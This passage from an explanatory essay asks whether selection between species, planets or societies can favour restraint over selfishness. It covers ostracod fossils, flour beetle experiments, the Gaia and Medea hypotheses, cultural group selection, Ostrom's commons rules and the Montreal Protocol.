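Many species in the nightshade family, which includes potatoes, tomatoes and tobacco, are self-incompatible, meaning their flowers reject the plant's own pollen. A mutant that accepts its own pollen has an immediate advantage. Suppose each plant makes one seed and its pollen fertilises one seed on another plant. An ordinary plant passes on two copies of its genes, one through each seed. A mutant that fertilises its own seed passes on two copies in that seed and a third through its pollen. It keeps this advantage unless its inbred seeds survive less than half as well as others. The mutant is also selfish in the biological sense, because it deprives another plant of the chance to father its seed.

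Plants in this family have repeatedly lost self-incompatibility, the ability to reject their own pollen, and the evidence suggests they have never regained it. The trait should therefore have become rare long ago unless something offset the losses. In *Species selection maintains self-incompatibility*, Goldberg, Kohn and colleagues (2010) used an evolutionary tree of the family to estimate how quickly species with and without the trait split and die out. Self-incompatible species diversified significantly faster, and the researchers concluded that this offsets the short-term advantage of self-fertilisation.

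Biologists later found a problem with the type of model they had used. It allows only one rate of diversification for each version of the trait. If one branch of the tree has produced many species because it reached a new continent, and most plants on that branch happen to be self-incompatible, the model can't represent the effect of the continent and attributes the extra species to self-incompatibility.

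In *Interaction among ploidy, breeding system and lineage diversification*, Zenil-Ferguson, Burleigh and colleagues (2019) therefore returned to the family with data on 651 species. They compared 29 models, some of which included an unobserved factor that could also speed up or slow down diversification. They also tested the number of chromosome sets, because a plant in this family that doubles its chromosomes loses self-incompatibility too. The best explanation combined the breeding system with an unobserved factor, so the trait identified in 2010 still mattered but did not account for the whole pattern. According to Zenil-Ferguson and colleagues, outcrossing lineages also seem to diversify faster in the primrose and evening primrose families.

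All these studies infer past extinctions from living species, which can be risky. In 2020, Stilianos Louca and Matthew Pennell proved that if speciation and extinction rates can both change freely over time, infinitely many histories of speciation and extinction fit any tree of living species equally well. Their proof doesn't directly cover models that compare traits, but fossils are a safer guide to which species died out and when.

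### Males that invest too much

Ostracods are small crustaceans with a hinged, two-part shell. In one group, males have longer shells than females to make room for a large organ that pumps sperm, so researchers can tell the sexes apart even in fossils. In *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods*, Martins, Puckett and colleagues (2018) studied 93 species that lived in what is now Mississippi between about 84 and 66 million years ago. They used the difference between male and female shells to measure how much males invested in competing to fertilise eggs.

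The estimated extinction rate was 0.64 per million years for species with the greatest male investment and 0.06 for those with the least, corresponding to expected species lifespans of 1.6 and 15.5 million years. Martins and colleagues fitted 576 models to the data, and those in which extinction depended on the difference between the sexes received 99.3% of the statistical support. Widespread species also survived better, as in most studies of fossils, but this did not explain the link between male investment and extinction. The results were similar for a second set of rocks in Alabama.

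This is some of the best evidence that competition within a species can shorten the species' life. The study measures extinction directly, and the effect is large. However, the evidence is correlational and uses shell shape as a proxy for investment, although in one living group the size difference between the sexes is associated with larger male organs. The ostracods also didn't ruin their surroundings. They are more like Dawkins's trees than his lions, because males spent resources on competing with each other that might otherwise have gone into survival.

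The fossils show only that species with less restraint died out sooner, not that animals evolved restraint for this reason. Turchin, who studies the evolution of human societies, therefore goes too far when he calls the result a clear example of selection at several levels and thinks Wynne-Edwards would have felt vindicated. Martins and colleagues found little sign that male investment affected how often species split into new ones.

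A follow-up study, *Shifts In Sexual Dimorphism Across a Mass Extinction In Ostracods* (Martins, Hunt and colleagues, 2020), also complicates Turchin's interpretation. It compared species from before and after the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Very high male investment became less common, as species selection would predict, but so did very low investment. The decline in high investment came largely from changes within surviving genera, not from the loss of genera with high male investment. Selection among the species within each genus could explain those changes, but so could ordinary selection on individuals.

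Male investment may change slowly enough for species selection to act on it. In comments on the blog post, Jones gives an estimate that selection would change human height about 60 times faster than it would change the difference in height between men and women. Most genes for height affect both sexes, so a change in one sex also changes the other. If the same is true of ostracod shells, a species with moderate male investment might keep it for a long time, even if males that invested slightly more did better.

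### Competition that keeps a population alive

Competition between males can also benefit a species. A male weakened by harmful mutations is less likely to win mates, so strong competition removes those mutations from the population faster.

Lumley, Michalczyk and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Sexual selection protects against extinction*. They kept flour beetles under strong or weak competition for about seven years. In one experiment, some populations had 90 males to 10 females and others had the reverse. In another, each female had either five males or one. The researchers then mated brothers with sisters, generation after generation. This exposes hidden harmful mutations because inbred young often inherit the same faulty gene from both parents.

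| History of the population | Families at the start | Average survival | Still breeding after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong competition | 108 | 8.9 generations | 8 |
| Weak competition | 108 | 6.3 generations | 0 |

No family with a history of weak competition produced young beyond the tenth generation.

The beetle result is compatible with the ostracod study because the two measured different things. Before testing the beetles, Lumley and colleagues bred them in single pairs for two generations to remove any lingering harm that males had done to females. The experiment therefore measured a long-term benefit of competition without its immediate harm. The fossil record reflects both, along with whatever else happened to the species over millions of years. Other experiments have had mixed results. In one study of fruit flies with many harmful mutations, populations bred better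 after 60 generations of minimal competition.

Evidence from living species is mixed as well. Martins and colleagues cite some studies that link sexual competition to a higher risk of extinction, including one of horn size in antelopes and their relatives, and others that find no effect. They report no study of wild populations in which sexual competition lowered the risk. Selfishness within a species therefore does not reliably predict how the species will fare. A selfish trait that makes individuals worse off on average this year may still help the population survive a crisis a hundred generations later, and species selection would then favour it.

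### Few species and many accidents

A typical genus has only a few species, so chance plays a large part in which of them survive. Suppose a genus has two greedy species and two restrained ones, and that over some period each greedy species has a 40% chance of dying out and each restrained one 20%. The number of greedy species that die out exceeds the number of restrained ones only 46% of the time. The numbers are equal in 39% of cases, and more restrained species die out in the other 15%. Jablonski calls such accidents species drift, by analogy with the random changes in small populations of animals.

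Species also die out for reasons unrelated to how they treat their food. If an asteroid killed three-quarters of all species regardless of their habits, the share of greedy species would stay the same on average. But with fewer species left, chance would have a larger effect on that share. A genus with two restrained species and two greedy ones might be reduced to a single greedy one.

Other traits can influence a species' survival more strongly. Wide range is among the most reliable predictors of survival in the fossil record, and a greedy species spread over three continents may well outlast a restrained one confined to an island. If so, greed will become more common among species because it happens to accompany a wide range, which Jablonski calls hitchhiking. Restraint can also become more common this way, even if it has not protected anything.

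### Filtering what already exists

Species selection is slow even when it consistently favours the same trait. With the 0.2 advantage in the first example, and no restrained species turning greedy, restrained species would take about 46 million years to go from 1% to 99% of the total. A gene with a steady 5% advantage would go from 1% to 99% of a population in about 190 generations, or less than a thousand years for an animal with a five-year generation.

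The difference matters most for traits that take many steps to build. An animal that limits its feeding to what the pasture can regrow would need to sense the state of the grass, stop eating while still hungry, and perhaps recognise and exclude others that don't stop. If this took 20 successive improvements, and each had to spread through species selection alone, the process would take more than 900 million years, longer than animals have existed.

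Jablonski accepts that sorting among species is generally too slow to build something like a wing, but he argues that it still matters because it can affect how many species have wings. In the same way, it can remove some of the species that happen to harm themselves most, and leave those in which individual advantage, kinship or a local food supply had already produced some restraint.

Selection between species can also favour those in which selfishness is hard to evolve. Two kinds of restrained species might last equally long while they stay restrained, but differ in how often restraint breaks down, with an average of once in 20 million years in the first kind and once in 7 million in the second. By the formula above, with *d* at 0.2, restraint would survive in 75% of species if all were of the first kind, but in only about 29% if all were of the second. Rankin and colleagues predict that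 genes which tie selfishness to a loss for the selfish individual, like the slime mould's *dimA*, will be common in nature, because species that have them last longer. Such links would still have to arise within a species for some other reason, and they would have to be hard for a single mutation to break.

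## When the damage reaches the whole planet

Selection between species can favour restraint only if restrained species suffer less than greedy ones, as they do when each species ruins only its own surroundings. Suppose 100 lakes each have their own species of alga, and half of these species slowly poison their water. The poisoners die out one by one, and spores from the clean lakes resettle the empty ones. If poisoners rarely reach another lake before they die out, nearly all the lakes end up with clean species.

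Now suppose the same 50 species release a gas that mixes through the whole atmosphere. If the gas is deadly enough, all 100 species die out and no spores remain. If it is milder and raises every species' risk of extinction equally, the clean species gain no advantage over the others. In the earlier grazing example, the share of restrained species rose because greedy species died out twice as fast. If the damage were global and gave every species the same extinction rate, that share would not change.

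Lenton, Daines and colleagues (2018), in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales*, reach the same conclusion about whole communities of microbes. In simulations of connected flasks, communities that improved their own flask became denser and spread into neighbouring ones, so conditions improved overall. But this works only if conditions differ between flasks and the effects reach the organisms that cause them without much delay. Some important features of the atmosphere and oceans meet neither requirement, because they are thoroughly mixed and change slowly.

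### A culprit that suffers more than its rivals

A global harm can still affect some species more than others. Suppose every species has a basic extinction rate of 0.1 per million years, and a gas adds 0.3 for the species that release it but only 0.1 for the rest. The rates are then 0.4 and 0.2, as in the grazing example, so species selection works against the gas-releasing species just as strongly as if the harm were local.

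This depends entirely on the difference in sensitivity. If a species that releases the gas evolves the same tolerance as its rivals, its extinction rate falls to 0.2 and it can go on polluting. Selection within the species favours such tolerance, as in the earlier example of polluting animals. Polluting species are often the most likely to evolve it, because the gas is most concentrated where they live. If they become more tolerant than their rivals, the pollution gives them an advantage.

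Until then, a culprit that is sensitive to the gas does limit the damage, because its numbers fall as the gas builds up and it releases less. This environmental feedback protects other species only if they can withstand more of the gas than the culprit can.

### Selection without rival planets

In the 1970s, the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life and its physical surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. Dawkins objected in 1982 that natural selection could produce such regulation only if there were many planets, most of them dead because their regulation had failed, and the successful ones reproduced. The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle discusses this objection in *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia*. He was an early critic of Gaia, but since 2014 he has argued that survival alone can partly substitute for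 reproduction.

Suppose 1,000 planets have life. On half of them, life stabilises the climate and has a 5% chance of dying out every 100 million years. On the others, the chance is 50%. After a billion years, about 299 of the first kind still have life, and probably one or none of the second. Life now stabilises the climate on nearly all the planets that still have it, although no planet has reproduced.

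Doolittle adds that life on the surviving planets keeps evolving, so it has more time to acquire other features that help it persist. These features can arise for unrelated reasons. His example is gene exchange among bacteria, which spreads because it benefits viruses and other mobile pieces of DNA but may also help nutrient cycles survive upheavals. But a planet that lasts longer also has more time to acquire a fatal feature. Planets that acquire one are no longer among the survivors, so the remaining planets can show a steady build-up of helpful features even if harmful ones are just as likely to arise.

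Lenton and colleagues describe a different process, sequential selection, which needs only one planet. If a new form of life changes the environment for the worse, it may cause a crisis, such as a nearly complete freezing of the planet, that leaves life only in a few refuges. Life then spreads from these refuges and changes the environment in a new way. The cycle repeats until life and the environment reach a state that corrects small disturbances. That state lasts until a new form of life or an outside shock disrupts it.

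This assumes that stable states exist, that life can reach one by trial and error, and that no crisis along the way kills everything. If each crisis has a 10% chance of killing everything, about 12% of planets survive 20 of them. Lenton and colleagues also point out that the process stops once it finds a state that is good enough, whereas natural selection can keep refining it.

In *Does Gaia Play Dice?*, Arthur and Nicholson (2023) reduce these ideas to dice games. A die stands for a planet, and the number it shows is how long the planet's current state will last.

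In the first game, the players roll many ten-sided dice once and remove each die after the number of steps it shows. The average number showing rises from 5.5 at the start to 9 at the eighth step, when only eights, nines and tens are left, although no die has changed. In the second game, the players use a single die and roll it again each time it has lasted the number of steps it shows. Someone who looks at a random moment sees a 7 on average, because a 10 lasts ten times as long as a 1, but later rolls are no better than earlier ones. Arthur and Nicholson conclude that the apparent improvement in both games is a sampling effect.

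In a third game, the die gains a higher-numbered face each time it shows its highest number. The average is then about 12 after 1,000 steps and about 120 after a million, so the planet does become more stable. The extra faces represent species that survive a crisis in refuges or as dormant cells, so life doesn't have to start again. But the rules guarantee much of this result. Every new face is higher than the old ones, although a new species can make things worse. No roll ends the game either, whereas *What doesn't kill Gaia makes her stronger* (2024) includes the possibility of total extinction. In its simulations, repeated mass extinctions make surviving planets more habitable in the long run, but each one may also end life.

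Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether to call any of this natural selection. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle accepts that Gaia doesn't reproduce as Lewontin's principles require, and suggests extending them to include persistence. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) similarly treats reproduction as only one way to accumulate improvements. Hermida and Okasha (2025) argue that such proposals still don't overcome the main objections, including one about the difference between an adaptation and a by-product. Arthur and Wilkinson, who support the Gaia hypothesis, think the label is irrelevant (*Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, 2026). They call selection by survival almost a tautology in its simplest form, but think it can explain more if the survivors also change.

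It is reasonable to call both processes "selection" if the word also covers sorting gravel with a sieve. Neither gives a restrained organism an advantage over a selfish neighbour, so selfish behaviour can still spread on a planet that has been stable for a billion years.

### A simulated greenhouse planet

In *Notes from the Greenhouse World*, Worden (2009) simulated a planet on which sequential selection can operate. Each species consumes one gas and releases another, and the mixture of gases sets the temperature, which can range from 0 to 100. A species grows fastest at its optimal temperature and can't survive more than 10 degrees away from it. Mutations can change only this optimum.

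The simplest version has one species, which turns a gas with no warming effect into a greenhouse gas. The greenhouse gas gradually breaks down into the first gas again. With Worden's numbers, and one unit of material in total, the temperature settles at

*T* = 50 − 2/(1 − *g*²/100)

where *g* is the gap between the actual temperature and the species' optimum.

| Optimal temperature | Actual temperature | Gap |
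|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29.5 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 39.0 | 9.0 |
| 40 | 46.5 | 6.5 |
| 48 | 48.0 | 0 |

Mutants that prefer slightly more warmth grow faster, so they replace the others. They then consume more, release more greenhouse gas and warm the planet further, but the temperature rises by less than their optimum does. The gap between the two therefore closes, and the population's share of all the material grows from about 30% to 48%.

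Worden would have called it a tragedy of the commons if mutants had widened the gap or driven the species extinct. Neither happened, so pursuing individual advantage doesn't always ruin what everyone shares. But the model makes this outcome easy to reach, because no mutant can gain by releasing more gas per unit of food and a species can adapt to any amount of heat. The species also never becomes more restrained. It warms the planet by 18.5 degrees and adapts to the heat, which would kill any neighbour that still needed a temperature near 20.

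Worden also simulated random communities of several species. Most were unstable at first but usually became stable after some species died out. Whenever evolution stopped, Worden added a new random species, which sometimes caused further extinctions before the community became stable again. One community became stable 17 times before all life on the planet died out.

Many of the extinctions along the way were not tragedies of the commons. In one case, a newcomer used up a gas that other species indirectly depended on, and one of those species died out. But the newcomer did well, and the temperature hardly changed.

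The final collapse did fit the pattern. A new species spread because it was slightly better adapted to the climate than a species that consumed the same gas. It replaced that species, and another died out too. The planet cooled slightly, which harmed the three remaining species. They then produced less of the gases that kept the planet warm, so it cooled faster. Everything died, including the new species, and no other planet could supply a replacement.

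Such collapses usually came after 10 to 30 changes in the community. Worden sees this as evidence of a tendency towards harmony, since each species can survive in only a fifth of the temperature range. The simulated communities do seem to recover often. But if life lasts about 20 changes on average, each change has roughly a 5% chance of ending it, and fewer than 1% of planets would survive 100 changes. Worden suggests that a community may become safe from newcomers once each gas has a species that consumes it, but did not have enough data to test this.

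### The Medea hypothesis and the rise of oxygen

The palaeontologist Peter Ward proposed nearly the opposite of the Gaia hypothesis in his 2009 book *The Medea Hypothesis*, named after the mother in Greek myth who kills her children. He argued that life tends to destroy the conditions that complex life needs, and that it helped cause several ice ages and mass extinctions.

The rise of oxygen is the clearest case of organisms changing the air for all other life. Cyanobacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that releases oxygen as waste. According to *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, traces of oxygen appeared in the air as early as 2.9 billion years ago, but reactions with other substances removed it. About 2.45 billion years ago, oxygen rose from around one part per million or less to roughly 1% of the atmosphere. It probably destroyed much of the methane that had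 kept the planet warm, and ice at times came close to the Equator.

Natural selection could not have prevented this. A cell that gave up oxygen-producing photosynthesis would have lost its source of energy without measurably changing the air, and the harm came hundreds of millions of years later. The cyanobacteria that produced the oxygen were also not especially sensitive to it. *A geological timescale for bacterial evolution and oxygen adaptation* (2025) infers from bacterial family trees that the ancestor of cyanobacteria could probably already use oxygen before it built up in the atmosphere, while most major groups of bacteria began as organisms that lived without it.

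Much less is certain about the victims. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* describes the resulting extinction as one of the most disastrous events in the history of life. Algeo and Shen (2023), in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, find little direct evidence of a mass extinction of microbes, though they consider a die-off a reasonable inference. Microbes leave few fossils that researchers can assign to a species, so nobody can count the losses. Family trees of living bacteria don't show the losses either, because they leave out groups that died out without descendants.

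Many microbes that can't tolerate oxygen survive today in places without it. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* reports extremely diverse communities at an oxygen-free site and much less diverse ones in nearby water that contains oxygen. This suggests that oxygen drove such microbes out of many habitats, but comparing two modern habitats can't show how many species disappeared.

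The rise in oxygen harmed some organisms but created opportunities for others. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists use the Great Oxidation Event and how organisms adapted to it*, lineages that used oxygen diversified faster than the rest afterwards, and animals later came to depend on oxygen.

Land plants may have caused similar damage. Algeo and Shen think the spread of these plants probably triggered two of the five largest mass extinctions of the past 540 million years. Roots broke up rock and released nutrients, which washed into the sea and fed huge blooms of algae. The blooms used up oxygen in the water, and the burial of carbon cooled the climate. The timing fits only roughly, because no known new group of plants appears just before the sharpest losses. If the explanation is right, most of the harm fell on tropical sea life, so selection between species would hardly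 have worked against the plants.

These cases show that life doesn't always correct the damage it does, but they don't show that it usually destroys itself. Boyle and colleagues (2025) regard it as an open question whether life helps keep the Earth habitable or merely survives because the planet stays habitable anyway.

### Why survival so far is weak evidence

Life on Earth has lasted for more than three and a half billion years, but this doesn't necessarily show that something corrects the damage, because observers can exist only on a planet where their ancestors survived.

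Suppose that life begins on a million planets. Perhaps 900,000 of them stay inhabited long enough for observers to evolve if life tends to correct its own damage, but perhaps only 100 do if survival is mostly luck. All observers would find an unbroken history of life on their own planet either way, so they can't use that history to work out which explanation is right. The existence of observers would be stronger evidence for self-correction if life had begun on only a few planets, because luck alone would then probably have produced no observers.

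Centauri Dreams' *Are Planets with Continuous Surface Habitability Rare?* (2021) describes a simulation in which only a few per cent of planets kept a habitable surface temperature for three billion years. Any inhabitants of those planets might think their climate was reliably stable, even if it had only narrowly avoided disaster. *Selection Principles for Gaia* (2019) argues that Gaia is a kind of observer effect if it rests only on survival or simple repeated resets.

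This effect applies only to the past. Because we exist, our ancestors must have survived long enough to have children, but our existence doesn't make it likely that our descendants will survive.

Other planets could provide better evidence. Lenton and colleagues expect inhabited planets to be older on average if life tends to stabilise its planet than if it doesn't, though the ages to expect from chance alone are hard to work out. Arthur and Nicholson predict that if life retains useful variety through each crisis, older inhabited planets will on average have stronger traces of life in their atmospheres.

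## Human behaviour, culture and institutions

Humans are changing the air and the oceans for all other life, as cyanobacteria once did, but within a few generations. Unlike cyanobacteria, people can foresee the damage and agree to stop causing it. Genetic evolution is far too slow to help, so whether people do so depends on customs, laws and choices.

### Four generations in a century

Suppose that half of all people carry a gene that makes them use more of a shared resource, and that carriers have 5% fewer children than non-carriers. After four generations, or about a century, there would be 81 carriers for every 100 non-carriers, so carriers would still make up about 45% of the population. Selection would take about 90 generations, or more than 2,000 years, to reduce them to 1%.

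Real behaviour would probably change even more slowly, because it also depends on upbringing, income and much else. Suppose that genes account for 40% of the differences in how much people use, and that the heavier-using half of the population has 5% fewer children than the other half. Average use would then fall by about 0.03 standard deviations in a century, according to the standard formula that animal breeders use. This is less than 2% if the standard deviation is half the average.

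Both examples assume that heavy users have fewer children than light users, but harm that everyone shares equally doesn't create this difference. If carriers of genes for heavy use make up 50% of the population and a warmer climate lowers everyone's fitness by 5%, their share stays at 50%. Unequal harm can even favour heavy users. Varella, Novaes and colleagues (2025) note in *Not evolved to save the planet* that climate damage falls disproportionately on people with low incomes, who tend to emit less. If it lowered light users' fitness by 3% and heavy users' by 1%, the heavy users' share would rise from 50% to 52% in a century, provided that genes accounted for the difference in use. But most of that difference isn't genetic. People in rich countries burn more fuel because they can afford to, so selection has little to act on.

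Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir compare human history with laboratory evolution. In one population of bacteria, the first beneficial mutation to spread to every cell took 2,500 generations, which would be 75,000 years for humans at 30 years per generation. In yeast that reproduced sexually, an early mutation took about 300 generations, or 9,000 years in human terms. They call these comparisons crude. They add that few human customs have lasted long enough to change our genes. One that did is dairy farming, which favoured people who could digest milk.

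### Are people evolved to be short-sighted and selfish?

If human genes won't change much in time, the tendencies people already have matter. In *The Nexus Between Evolution and Climate Change* (ProSocial World, 2021), Helen Camakaris and James Dyke blame missed emissions targets on "evolutionary mismatch". They argue that most human instincts and biases evolved in the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago, and that some, such as self-interest and short-sightedness, now cause trouble. They hope that cultural change can compensate.

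The biologist Dustin Penn argued in *The Evolutionary Roots of Our Environmental Problems* (2003) that Western culture can't be the only cause of these problems, because humans have damaged their surroundings for a very long time. He thinks evolution helps explain why people exhaust shared resources, why they value a benefit less the later it comes, and why they cherish plants and animals. In his view, education isn't enough to change behaviour, and people also need incentives, including the prospect of a good reputation.

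Varella and colleagues reject the belief that people live in harmony with nature until modern society corrupts them. They cite the Piro of Peru, who hunt whatever brings in the most meat for their effort, even when the species is vulnerable to local extinction. They also describe a comparison of 186 societies, in which reverence for nature was common but had no significant association with the condition of a society's environment. Many traditional societies did little damage because they had few people, simple tools and no markets to sell to. Varella and colleagues also reject the belief that human nature dooms conservation, citing Pacific islanders, who developed ways to conserve marine life long before Western societies did.

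Varella and colleagues conclude that restraint and destruction each result from evolved tendencies interacting with particular circumstances, and that neither is built into human nature. This is sensible, but almost any behaviour would fit it. Experiments give more definite information about how people behave now.

In 2022, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues published a study of discounting, the preference for immediate rewards over later ones, among more than 13,000 people in 61 countries. They found similar patterns of choice everywhere, but the strength of the preference varied with inequality and other economic conditions in each country.

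In 2014, Oliver Hauser and colleagues tested whether people would hold back for the sake of later generations. Five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the next group of five got a full pool; otherwise, the next group got nothing. Most players took a sustainable amount, but a greedy minority nearly always ruined the pool. For example, if four players take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60, which is over the limit. When the players voted and everyone received the median choice (10 in this example), the pool usually survived. Voting worked only if the result bound all the players.

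People will also pay to punish those who don't cooperate. In experiments that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, members of groups of four could put money into a common pot. Each unit returned 0.4 to every member, so the giver lost 0.6 while the group gained 0.6. Contributions fell over time, but they rose when players could pay to fine one another, even though no two players met more than once. In a later study of 16 cities, players in some cities often punished those who gave generously, and fines raised cooperation much less there.

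None of this shows why the tendencies evolved. One possible explanation is that our ancestors often died young, so those who ate their food immediately did better than those who saved it. But similar reasoning would favour patience wherever people had to store food for the winter, so this kind of reasoning could explain either patience or impatience. Researchers can't check it by comparing how many children patient and impatient people had in the Pleistocene, because those numbers can't be recovered.

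Varella and colleagues cite a synthesis of 430 studies in which direct attempts to change behaviour increased sustainable behaviour by only 2–7% compared with control groups. They think prices, infrastructure and institutions influence behaviour more than messages aimed at individuals do, and they don't take the small effects as proof that human nature prevents change.

### Selection between societies

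Customs and institutions can also undergo selection. In cultural group selection, they spread because the societies that have them outlast or outgrow others, or are copied by them. The Price equation can describe this process, but customs don't spread in quite the same way as genes.

Migration makes groups genetically alike, but newcomers to a society may adopt its customs. Suppose that 90% of the people in one village leave part of their land unploughed each year, and 10% do so in another. In each generation, the villages exchange a tenth of their members. If each young person copies one random adult, the gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to about 9 in ten generations. If each instead copies the majority of three random adults, the villages settle at about 94% and 6%. This tendency, called conformity, preserves the differences between groups that group selection depends on. But it preserves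 the second village's custom just as well, so it doesn't in itself favour restraint.

Copying also lets a society lose a bad custom without dying out. Suppose 1% of villages have a useful rule, and each initially passes it on to another village about once every ten years. The rule then reaches 99% of villages in about 90 years, while a gene with a 5% advantage would need about 190 generations to spread as far. Cultural group selection is much slower if groups have to die out. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated from records of group extinctions in New Guinea that a custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

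*Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* describes both routes. Lobster fishers there work in groups called gangs. If one gang puts radios on its boats, its neighbours can see the antennas and copy the idea. They can't see a good bookkeeping system, but it may still become more common if gangs without one tend to fail.

Societies also differ more in their customs than in their genes. In 2009, Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated that differences between neighbouring countries accounted for about 8% of the variation in people's stated values, compared with about 0.5% of genetic variation. This share is used in place of relatedness, as it was for the two groups of 100 animals. By that reasoning, competition between countries could favour a custom of restraint if the country's gain was more than about 12 times the loss to those who followed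 the custom. For a gene, the gain would have to be about 200 times the loss. Both figures assume that the gain stays within the country.

For *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) interviewed 759 people from four herding peoples in Kenya. People were more willing to cooperate with members of another group if its culture resembled their own, as the theory of cultural group selection predicts. But this may be because people find it easier to trust those whose behaviour they can predict, so the result doesn't show that competition between groups produced their customs.

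Critics of cultural group selection accept that societies compete but doubt other parts of the theory. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, argues that people evaluate their group's customs and reshape them to serve their own interests, rather than simply adopting them. If so, a society's members may keep a rule because it benefits them, whether or not it helps their society outcompete others.

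Another objection is that copying can spread selfishness too. If a careful fisher earns 100 a day and a greedy one earns 110, neighbours who imitate success will copy the greedy one, perhaps within a single season. *Why humans might help strangers* cites models in which conformity makes helping harder to evolve, and others in which nonconformists do better than conformists. It concludes that helping that leaves the helper worse off seems to evolve more easily through genes than through culture. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* accepts that conformity makes groups more uniform, but adds that the benefits of cooperation can partly cancel out when groups compete. The same thing happened to the restrained animals whose group couldn't gain extra places.

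These objections weaken the claim that cultural group selection explains why humans cooperate so much, but such selection could still be one way that useful rules spread.

### One planet and many competing societies

Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) argue in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (the present period of global human impact) that cultural group selection helped to cause today's environmental crisis and will work against solving it. Societies that extracted more from their surroundings grew, and larger societies developed still better ways of extracting. Rules to protect a resource usually came only after a society had grown large enough to control it and had begun to damage it. Wolf (2024), in *Evolution might stop humans from solving climate change, researchers say*, gives the example of the United States, which in 1990 regulated the emissions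 that cause acid rain, after many lakes and rivers had become acidic.

This process can produce restraint if each society bears the consequences of its own behaviour. A country that ruins its soil may decline while its neighbours prosper, and others can then copy the neighbours. But a stable climate requires rules that cover the whole world and, as Waring and colleagues point out, there is only one world, so selection has no competing worlds to act on.

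People can choose a policy because it makes them better off than they would otherwise be, even when selection, which depends on relative success, works against it. Suppose there are 200 equal countries, and one of them spends 1 to prevent damage of 400. If the damage would have stayed within its borders, the country gains 399 and pulls far ahead of the others. If the damage would have spread evenly over the world, each country is spared 2, so the country that paid is better off by 1 and each of the others by 2. Its government has a good reason to act because its citizens gain, but selection between countries works against the policy because the country falls behind its rivals.

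Waring and colleagues think companies face even stronger pressure than countries to extract resources. They estimate that there are 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average, and about 200 countries, which last about 250 years. Selection should therefore be much faster between companies. Companies can also often move elsewhere, while a country has to live with the damage to its own territory.

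As evidence for selection, Varella and colleagues show that carbon emissions per person are higher in countries with higher levels of human development, and that total emissions are higher in companies with more revenue. These correlations are weak evidence, because wealth can raise both emissions and living standards without one country's customs displacing another's. The link between wealth and emissions also isn't fixed. They cite studies in which some economies have grown with a smaller rise in emissions, although they call this decoupling limited.

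The stronger part of the argument is that competition between countries can't be relied on to produce restraint that benefits all of them equally, for the same reason that selection between species can't prevent damage to a shared atmosphere. The claim that competition will defeat deliberate attempts at restraint is less certain. Waring and colleagues admit that most evidence for cultural group selection comes from case studies. They also point out that models of how societies come to manage resources leave out complex thought and foresight, so people may solve shared problems more easily than the models predict.

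### Rules that people make on purpose

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) used a shared pasture to show that foresight may not prevent overuse. Each herder can see that extra animals are ruining the pasture but still adds more, because holding back alone won't save it. Hardin wrote that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all" and favoured private ownership or enforced limits.

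The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people who share a resource can often set limits on its use themselves. One of her cases was the Swiss village of Törbel, which adopted a rule in 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Winter fodder came from each family's own land, so a family's own supply of fodder limited its use of the shared pasture. The rule was also easy to check by counting the cows.

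An official fined rule-breakers and kept half of the money. Paying the official for this work dealt with the free-rider problem that limits policing in animals. Fines also impose a loss on the person whose actions harm everyone. If an extra cow is worth 100 francs and the official catches one offender in four, the fine must exceed 400 francs to make cheating unprofitable on average.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom found that lasting arrangements in such cases usually had clear limits on who could use the resource, and that the users helped make the rules. They watched one another or hired monitors who answered to them, and penalties began small and grew with repeated offences. The users also had inexpensive ways to settle disputes, and governments let them run their own affairs.

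Ostrom picked many of her cases because they had lasted, so they show that self-government can work but not how often it does. She also described failures, including some Turkish fisheries. A 2010 review of 91 later studies found good support for most of her principles. However, her successful cases mainly involved local resources whose users could exclude outsiders, which countries cannot do to one another with the atmosphere.

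The Montreal Protocol shows that countries can agree to protect a shared environment. Manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and countries signed the treaty in 1987. Every country in the United Nations has since joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty originally covered. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

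The damage CFCs did to the ozone layer was both diffuse and delayed, since some CFCs stay in the air for a century. Neither genetic selection nor selection between societies could have stopped this damage in time. The Montreal Protocol worked partly by changing countries' incentives. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch to substitutes.

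Self-interest helped too. The treaty at first required countries only to halve their use of CFCs. In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that halving CFC use would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country did the same. Most of the benefit would come from fewer deaths from skin cancer. The United States was therefore like the country in the earlier example that gains by acting even though others gain as well.

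Scientists detected cheating on the CFC ban through monitoring. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

Waring and colleagues count the Montreal Protocol among the global environmental rules that already exist, so their theory doesn't imply that such rules are impossible. But the protocol was an unusually favourable case, because a few companies made most of the CFCs and could develop substitutes at modest cost.

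### Are people prudent predators of fish?

Dawkins cited fishing rules as an example of human prudence. In *Natural selection and species self-destruction* (2009), Milan called this a terrible example and described modern fishing as "a global industrialized effort to smash all marine ecosystems to dust".

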